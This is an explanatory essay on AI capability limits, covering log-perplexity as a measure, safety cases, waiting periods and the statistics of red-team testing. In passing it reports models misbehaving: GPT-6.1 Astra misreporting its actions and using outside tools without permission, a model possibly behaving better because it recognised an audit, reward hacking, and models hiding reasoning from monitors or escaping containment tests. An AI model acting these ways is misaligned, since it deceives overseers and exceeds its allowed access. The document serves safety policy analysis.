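The last row is the reason for the proposal, because it is where Pachocki expects capabilities that OpenAI may not yet be testing for. OpenAI is already close to that range. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732. Two more improvements of that size would take OpenAI through the entire range.

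He argues that pretraining creates a model's surprising abilities, while prompting and later training bring them out. Developers who want warning of the next such abilities should therefore monitor pretraining. They can also keep using the same measure of pretraining for years, whereas GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks designed for GPT-2 and GPT-3. They can take the measurement before later training begins, which matters if that training brings its own risks.

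Pachocki also expects AI to speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI gave its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before a model with a score of about 0.76 suddenly began to solve them. He thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up. AI has already helped design OpenAI's most recent models, though he attributes most of the company's rapid progress in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing.

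He proposes that developers set common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes as it works. After reaching the first milestone, developers would set another limit. He also wants shared rules for testing such models and challenging their safety cases to be in place by the time anyone first uses the models.

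This argument depends on how likely an unforeseen danger is. In the earlier worked example, holding a model back lost 60, safeguards lost 10, and a dangerous release lost 1,000. If safeguards do nothing against an unforeseen danger, releasing the model with safeguards has an expected loss of 10 plus 1,000 times the probability of that danger. Holding the model back is better once the probability passes 5%. Pachocki does not estimate how likely the capabilities he expects are, or how many of them would be dangerous. Waiting is also worthwhile only if the developer uses the time to improve its monitoring.

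### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

Eight days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, adopted limits on capability as company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the industry limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each level. For the first level, OpenAI thinks the test should be whether people can still monitor the models.

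The company called log-perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. It wants shared standards partly because it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were as careful. If competitors joined, a common limit would address the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

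Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI also did not explain how to turn log-perplexity into a comparison with people. A score of 0.70 does not correspond to any particular degree of superiority over people, so somebody would have to measure that separately.

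### Whether the scores are comparable

Two companies could get different scores for equally good predictions because they divide text into tokens differently. If a model's errors on a file add up to 800 and the file has 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80. If another company's system divides the same file into 900 longer tokens, the same total gives 0.89. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An uncorrected move to longer tokens would make the newer models look worse than they are.

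Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem. Choosing the test text is harder. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the sample as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. OpenAI's models may still have an advantage on it, because they may have learned from similar code. A model could also improve at biology without getting better at predicting code, so a measure meant to cover every kind of danger could miss that improvement. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but says he chose these figures because OpenAI relies on them most.

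Anthropic published its own scores on 4 December. They fall from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November. Anthropic and OpenAI use different data and units, so these scores are not evidence that Anthropic is far ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

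According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sharp fall on OpenAI's graph in 2026 might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, since OpenAI had used only a small amount of test data. Anthropic's scores also fell more than twice as fast between April and November 2026 as between March 2023 and February 2025, which an artefact in OpenAI's data would not explain. The two companies could still have made similar mistakes.

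To put a limit into practice, an independent evaluator could keep a varied body of text secret and measure how well every company's pretrained model predicts it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so this seems feasible at least for those two. Google and Microsoft may be harder to persuade. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, while Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score, which means better prediction, doesn't prove accuracy. The researchers are right, since predicting a common mistake in the text improves a model's score, but this is a better reason to distrust the model's answers than to think the model harmless.

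### Where to put the limit

Pachocki concedes that it was not clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which scores. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger statement from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". This unpredictability supports Pachocki's claim that developers can't rely on a list of expected dangers. But it also weakens his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70, which he extrapolates from recent progress without a method for predicting which capabilities a given score will bring.

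No model can reach a score of zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if that minimum is 0.60, but only about a fifth if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects small gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so a limit that seems cautious could be set far too late.

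The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from the newsletter Notes from the Circus, argues against measuring intelligence on a single scale and questions whether equal steps on any such scale represent equal amounts of intelligence. That is a fair criticism of the phrase "model IQ", but a limit can work without a theory of intelligence if log-perplexity tracks closely enough the capabilities that developers fear. The evidence on that is mixed.

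### Gains from later training

After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. Much of the progress in reasoning came from this stage, which barely changes log-perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He thinks nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, and that pretraining began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

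This was Kaplan's first objection. He compared log-perplexity with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which more capable models score higher. 机器之心 reports the figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity (company's own scale) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
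| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the two companies' index scores are not strictly comparable.*

A limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. From GPT-4o to o3, the index score rose by 22 points while log-perplexity hardly changed. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. A very low loss is a good reason to expect a powerful model, but a high loss can't establish the most a model might do. This is a serious weakness for release decisions, because a developer needs to know that maximum to rule out danger.

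Pachocki had already listed this as a weakness of his measure, and he has a partial answer. If later training mostly brings out abilities that pretraining created, then o3's reasoning was latent in the kind of model OpenAI had in 2023, and a limit on pretraining would still restrict what later training has to work with. GPT-4's score did coincide with the point at which step-by-step reasoning became productive. But nobody in 2023 could have predicted from that score how much reinforcement learning would add, so anyone setting a limit would have to leave a margin for improvements not yet invented.

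### What a limit would encourage

A limit would give companies a reason to make their models look weaker, and Kaplan's second objection is that this is easy to do with log-perplexity. Developers usually reduce the size of each adjustment to the model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the error. A company could change that schedule, or train the model partly for something other than predicting the next token, and get a worse score without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for log-perplexity, so they wouldn't object. To get a worse score on a broad set of useful tasks, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and an auditor would have a better chance of catching the misreporting.

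Kaplan also fears that companies would respond by using smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning. That could make the models less safe. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of tasks, and if the reward for one has a flaw, the model may learn to pursue the score instead of doing what its developer wanted. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report on his article, lists four models' scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest of the four.

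Kaplan himself says that four models from one company are weak evidence for this. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit. OpenAI worries that better pretraining also lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that this happens, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning on request better than earlier models could. He hopes that the models used as monitors will improve along with the models they watch. Until somebody shows that they do, Pachocki has a good case for a limit that depends on monitoring.

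OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than the headlines about their exchange suggest. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" and presents its drawbacks as problems that a complete system would need to mitigate. OpenAI never proposed using log-perplexity alone, though it hasn't named the other measurements. On 30 November, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations without naming a concrete alternative. Four days later, Kaplan proposed combining an index of finished models' capabilities, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model for that research.

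Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called log-perplexity a natural measure on which to base limits. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was not sure it was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes both.

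### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created the index that Kaplan favours. Epoch built it from nearly 40 benchmarks, using a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The index can therefore compare models that were never run on the same benchmark.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test and a second, newer model scores 88%. A third model, the newest, has taken only a harder test, on which it scores 50% and the second model scores 12%. On a simple version of the scale, each of these gaps is two points, so the third model is four points above the first. Epoch can keep extending the scale this way as old tests become saturated, provided some models get informative scores on both old and new tests.

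The index includes the gains from reinforcement learning because it uses finished models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's log-perplexity was almost flat in that period. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's log-perplexity had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before since the start of 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index. No fixed rule for converting one score into the other would have worked in both periods.

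The index also needs a steady supply of harder tests. Understanding AI reports that the best score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025. Errors in about 6.5% of the questions make it almost impossible to score much above 93% without cheating, so the test has little room left to show improvement. METR has the same difficulty with newer, more demanding work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure.

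Different companies' scores on the index may not be comparable. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to online notes titled *Epoch AI*. Its internal and public data overlap so little that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. A common limit would require a common set of tests, some of them kept secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

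Researchers have tried to predict specific abilities from general scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some worked directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general score. Forecasts like these could help a developer set a limit below the level at which a known dangerous capability would appear. They can't do this for an unlisted capability, because there are no past results showing how it rises with the general score.

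Developers could use both measures and stop at whichever limit they reached first, such as a log-perplexity of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale or an index score of 190. The index might reflect gains from later training, like o3's, and a low log-perplexity might be a sign of abilities that no benchmark yet covers. But a model could stay within both limits even if it gained a dangerous ability through reinforcement learning in an area that the benchmarks leave out.

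## The case for strong safeguards whenever danger cannot be ruled out

If a developer's tests can't show that a model is below a danger threshold, the developer can treat it as though it were above. It then has to show that the whole system is safe, including the model's training, filters and monitors, access limits and protection against theft. An unclear result is therefore enough to require safeguards, whereas a rule that applies only once a model is shown to have crossed the threshold would let the developer carry on without them.

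Leading developers now accept much of this in principle. The capability limits OpenAI proposed in November, covered in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), would leave the burden of proof with developers. Amodei would put something similar into law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on his November essay, he wants the authorities to be able to block the training or use of a model whose protections don't match its capabilities.

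### Why a clean result may not be enough

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the theoretical case in December 2024. They observe that arguments for a model's safety often depend on two premises. One is that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it hasn't shown in tests. The other is that testers will see weaker warning signs, which Barnett and Thiergart call precursor capabilities, before a dangerous capability arrives. They think neither premise is secure enough to support policy.

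A model's failure on a test is much less informative than its success. If a model breaks into a test system, it can do at least that much. If it doesn't, it may only have lacked a better tool, more training or a useful example. Models can learn from material in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might manage all of them with the right examples. Test results therefore set a minimum for the protection a model needs, but they don't show how much protection would be enough.

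Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse, because the only abilities that matter there are those an attacker could bring out. If testers are better at bringing out these abilities than any attacker and still can't get dangerous help, the result is reassuring. A developer can give its testers an advantage by letting them use versions of the model without safety training, or by letting them train it for the dangerous task. The testers lose this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. Barnett and Thiergart think current tests fall well short of this standard, and that testers may never match a determined state. The exception doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities the testers never found.

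Precursor abilities are useful warnings only if they appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ones. Suppose a dangerous task takes four times as long as the precursor task, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months. Models would then master the dangerous task eight months after the precursor. A developer that tests every three months would get at least five months' notice. If progress became four times as fast, the gap would shrink to two months, and a model could acquire both abilities between tests. A single new technique could also produce both at once, in which case more frequent tests wouldn't help.

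The argument is convincing that a clean result doesn't prove safety, but less convincing as a reason to discount clean results altogether. In the earlier loss example, a clean result from a test that caught 90% of dangerous models cut the chance of danger from 5% to 0.65%, which was enough to change the decision. The value of a clean result depends on how often tests miss something, and Barnett and Thiergart's main example of a bad miss is GPT-4 Turbo, an old model that needed a lot of help from the software around it. They still consider tests useful as a sign of "the latest point at which action must be taken".

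The record on precursors is mixed. In hacking, OpenAI had a warning, because it had been treating models as High for six months before it became concerned that Astra was Critical. But the warning did not prevent its models from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, before it had rated any model Critical.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping novices make biological weapons but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. This level brought tighter security against theft of the model and stronger barriers to weapons-related requests.

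OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out computer tasks. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned about the risk of biological weapons in June and rated the agent High the next month. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and described the rating as a precaution. It had announced in June that it was strengthening its safeguards, so at least some of that work had begun before the release.

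By December 2025, OpenAI was applying the presumption to future models. It told Axios that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in hacking. Fouad Matin of OpenAI said the main reason was the models' ability to work for long periods. In February 2026, the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking, again as a precaution. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with every launch since.

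It is hard to know whether these precautions were necessary. If nobody uses a protected model to cause serious harm, the safeguards may have worked, the model may never have been dangerous, or nobody may have tried. A developer can learn more by continuing to test the model with its safeguards removed.

### What OpenAI learned about Astra

After only a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It was still testing the model when it announced this on 7 August. OpenAI began moving work on the model into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools. It also better protected Astra's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and monitored every task in which Astra acted as an agent, including during training.

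OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the tighter security. On 18 August, a significant number of the company's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new environments first, to reduce delays to the research meant to make the precautions unnecessary.

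By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical. This included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and its results on newer browser flaws. More direct evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that reached the underlying computer. In the operating system, it used several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

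The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected critical systems and to flaws of every severity, while OpenAI's public account describes only a few targets, so somebody had to judge that Astra would also succeed elsewhere. That judgement seems reasonable and probably made little difference to the level of protection, which OpenAI had been raising since 7 August. The new evidence may have been more useful for deciding what the safeguards had to prevent. OpenAI concluded that they had to stop people from using Astra to attack hardened systems and stop Astra from taking unauthorised actions. Astra could take such actions inside the company even if OpenAI never released it.

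OpenAI then argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It measured how often Astra refused harmful requests and tested what the model did after an automatic reviewer rejected one of its actions. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. But OpenAI published this argument two days before the release, while its own testers were still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards, and it left much of the detail to a later document.

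### Safety cases

The most systematic way to defend a whole set of safeguards is a safety case. The developer starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then see which claims the conclusion depends on and what would follow if one were false. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this form of argument to older safety-critical industries.

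Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups on 16 November. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

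Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would try to subvert its developer, and a 10% chance that the monitors would miss the attempt. If these are independent, the chance of an undetected attempt is 1%. But a model inclined to subvert its developer may be unusually good at hiding its reasoning. If the monitors would miss half of such a model's attempts, the chance rises to 5%. A safety case that listed the safeguards without accounting for how they might fail together would understate the risk by a factor of five.

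On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines under which developers should write a safety case before using reinforcement learning to train a frontier model, according to IT之家's report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training. The managers responsible for the training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the training would pause automatically.

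The guidelines fall well short of what engineers expect in aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the full list would be a huge improvement on current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. Otherwise, a company whose containment worked could mistake its clean record for evidence that its models were well behaved.

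A developer also chooses what evidence to put in its own safety case. Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could satisfy a legal duty to write risk reports without taking it seriously, and the same concern applies to safety cases. Outside assessors can help, and Apollo says OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a finding. Mowshowitz also argues that the access provided falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September.

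### A model held back for its behaviour

This approach can catch problems that a capability threshold can't, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. Jain said it was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

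GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's highest danger level in hacking, but the company released it, partly because it stayed within its instructions during tests. A successor with the same capabilities would have lacked that evidence. A rule based only on capability would have given no reason to treat the two models differently, but a safety case does, because one of the claims it depends on is that the model behaves well.

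The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a model its customers wanted. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons to hold back a product that misreports its work. OpenAI also expects to use the same underlying model for further training, so it didn't lose the whole investment. A harder test would be a model that customers liked and that behaved well, but whose safeguards OpenAI couldn't defend.

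Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and restricted the internal use of one. Amodei said the reason for the pause was that the company's misuse classifiers, the automatic filters that look for harmful use, weren't good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). For both decisions, Anthropic only had to conclude that its protections were inadequate, without showing that a model would cause harm.

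### Waiting periods

Amodei favours a waiting period between the end of a model's training and its use in building a successor. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for frontier models with greatly improved capabilities, and to let the responsible agency extend that period. Anthropic is trialling its own 14-day wait. According to Mynavi News, the company may still use the model for security and safety research during those 14 days if it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

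A waiting period is meant to give people time to study a model before it influences the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. Researchers don't need to know in advance which capability they are looking for, so the wait offers some protection against dangers that nobody has listed.

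Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and a serious attempt by experts to misuse the model, but not for an investigation like METR's at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks. The longer period could allow for one, but would slow development much more. If a company produces a new frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait prevents it from using each model in research on the next for about a quarter of that time. A 60-day wait would rule out that use entirely, unless the company delayed the next model.

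The regulator's power to extend the waiting period may matter more than the period's initial length. If a 60-day wait ends automatically, a company that finds something worrying on day 59 can still start using the model on day 61. A waiting period also covers only one danger, the use of AI to speed up its own development. It would not stop a customer from misusing a model the company had already released.

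Competition limits how long any company will wait voluntarily. In WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei calls even the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal waiting period would also bind rivals in the same country. Johnson reports that, rather than limits on computing power for research, Amodei favors rules that stop training until safeguards catch up, because these rules reward companies for making their technology safer.

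### The cost of false alarms

Treating every doubtful model as dangerous means restricting some that are harmless. Even when a model is dangerous, the restrictions also affect its ordinary users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including cyber defense and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. ChatGPT users might be able to review the model's action and continue, but when software uses Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

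False alarms can greatly outnumber real ones even if a monitor is accurate. Suppose customers give a model 10 million tasks, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 95 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would still leave about 1,000 false alarms. People who review that many are likely to start dismissing alarms too quickly, which makes the monitor less useful for safety as well as more annoying.

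OpenAI applies the same presumption to individual alerts inside the company. Its staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is sensible when a pause loses a few hours of computing and might prevent another break-in. It would be harder to defend if the pause interrupted a hospital's response to a cyberattack.

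Developers can reduce these drawbacks by giving different users different levels of access. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky and plans to give approved defenders more of Astra's hacking abilities. Some safeguards are also cheap enough to use on every model. Even OpenAI's internal monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs, costs much less than abandoning the work. Caution by default is easier to justify as safeguards become cheaper, because a false alarm then wastes less.

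### Safeguards also need testing

A developer that relies on safeguards still has to measure capability, because it has to know what the safeguards must withstand. OpenAI says it checks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for "the model's capabilities and access". Its August rules required monitoring in training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the company had to judge a model's capability to know whether the requirement applied.

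Barnett and Thiergart's objection to capability tests also applies to tests of safeguards. OpenAI's testers can show that safeguards can fail by tricking a model into giving forbidden help, but if they don't succeed, somebody more skilled might. OpenAI also tests the isolated systems in which it trains new models by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from them. This test is demanding, but it is least reliable when the new model is much more capable than the models that tested its containment.

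Even so, testing safeguards may be easier than measuring a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer can assume that any user who gets past the safeguards will receive dangerous help, so it doesn't have to measure how dangerous that help would be. It can also choose safeguards that depend less on the model's particular skills. Keeping a model off the internet during training, as OpenAI now does, limits the damage it could do by hacking or by some ability nobody has thought to test. The developer can restrict the model's access much less after release, when customers want it to browse websites, run software and handle their files.

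### When every model is dangerous

As models improve, developers may have to treat every new one as dangerous. OpenAI's framework is already close to this point for hacking. It has only two levels, and Astra has reached the higher one, Critical. A successor ten times better at hacking would still be Critical, so the rating would give the company no additional warning. The framework permits the release of Critical models with sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI did release Astra, although Axios described Critical in 2025 as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly.

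A safety case can still distinguish between such models, as the treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. The developer could demand more evidence for each increase in capability, or release a model only for uses in which the evidence is strong. But someone has to decide when the evidence is too weak to continue at all. Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative red lines. If a test result reached one, development would stop until the developer had a more principled argument for safety. They expect strong pressure at that point to accept a quick fix or dismiss the test as unreliable.

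They also admit that they have no adequate answer to what would make AI systems safe, because nobody understands the systems well enough to guarantee it. A regulator that insisted on a guarantee would therefore, in practice, ban frontier models. Some politicians want roughly that for the most powerful systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would reach that conclusion.

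If regulators accept less than a guarantee, they have to decide how much evidence is enough. Clean test results will probably remain part of that evidence, even if the rules require more than that. Twenty thousand failed attempts to get dangerous help from a model should count for more than twenty, and regulators need a way to decide how much more.

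## How much testing shows that a capability is absent

Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much more evidence 20,000 failed attempts provide than twenty. Suppose testers give a model many dangerous tasks of the same kind, and it has the same chance of succeeding at each, called its success rate, *p*. The developer chooses a tolerated rate, *p*₀, and wants evidence that *p* is below it. The testers start by assuming that *p* is at least *p*₀. They reject this assumption only if it would make the chance of their results 5% or less, the conventional threshold.

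### Zero successes

A model with success rate *p* fails *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see *n* failures and no successes, the highest rate they can't yet exclude is the one that makes this probability exactly 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives a bound of 13.9% after 20 trials in which nothing bad happened and 5.8% after 50. After 20,000 such trials, the bound would be 0.015%.

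The formula also gives the number of trials a developer needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 clean trials to show a rate below 1% and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1%.

| True success rate | Chance of passing a 299-trial test | Clean trials needed to show a lower rate | Expected successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 10,000 |
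| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 299,572 | 10 |

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost always fail every trial in the 299-trial test, but will succeed about 100 times in a million attempts. The test is still adequate if the developer only set out to show a success rate below 1%, but it doesn't justify reporting that the model can't do the task.

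How low to set the tolerated rate depends on how easily an attacker can try again and recognise a success. A program can attack software thousands of times and detect immediately when an attack works, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 could matter a lot. Somebody following a model's instructions in a laboratory may need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong, and would give up long before making 10,000 attempts. Company thresholds are worded too vaguely to determine this rate.

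Models that are only fairly safe will also often fail the 299-trial test. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the tolerated rate, will succeed at least once, and therefore fail the test, about 78% of the time. Testers can allow for one success by running more trials. At most one success in 473 trials supports the same conclusion as none in 299, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% then passes 92% of the time instead of 74%.

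### From a clean result to a decision

The probability that a model is safe after a clean run of 299 trials depends partly on what the developer believed beforehand, so the run alone does not establish a 95% chance of safety. In the earlier worked example, the developer thought a model had a 5% chance of being dangerous and needed to get below 1% before it could do without safeguards. Suppose that dangerous models succeed in 1% of trials and safe ones never do. A clean run then cuts the 5% to about 0.26%, well below the threshold. If dangerous models succeed in only 0.1% of trials, the same run cuts it only to 3.8%, and the developer would need 1,650 clean trials to get below 1%.

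Kaur derives a general rule in which the evidence required rises with the initial probability of danger and the harm from missing it. A regulator might start from even odds that a model is dangerous and consider an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay. To distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time, the regulator would need 915 trials with no harmful answers. If the rates were 0.01% and 0.005%, it would need about 92,000.

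The same method shows that, contrary to a common view, one success does not always outweigh any number of failures. AdvBench is a well-known set of 520 harmful requests. A clean run, in which the model gives no harmful answers, favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. A single harmful answer would still favour the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate should give about five. But a clean run favours a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, and a single harmful answer favours the higher of those rates by 1.5 to 1. These comparisons concern how often a model does something. As Barnett and Thiergart argued, a success that testers can reproduce nearly settles whether the model can do it at all, while a clean run adds very little.

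### Fewer trials and more capabilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, gives exact tests for claims that a capability is absent, and calculates how likely each test is to clear a model that lacks the capability. It also proposes a sequential procedure, in which testers check the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. *Physical AI* describes a similar approach to comparing robots, in which a sequential test reduced the number of trials by up to 32%.

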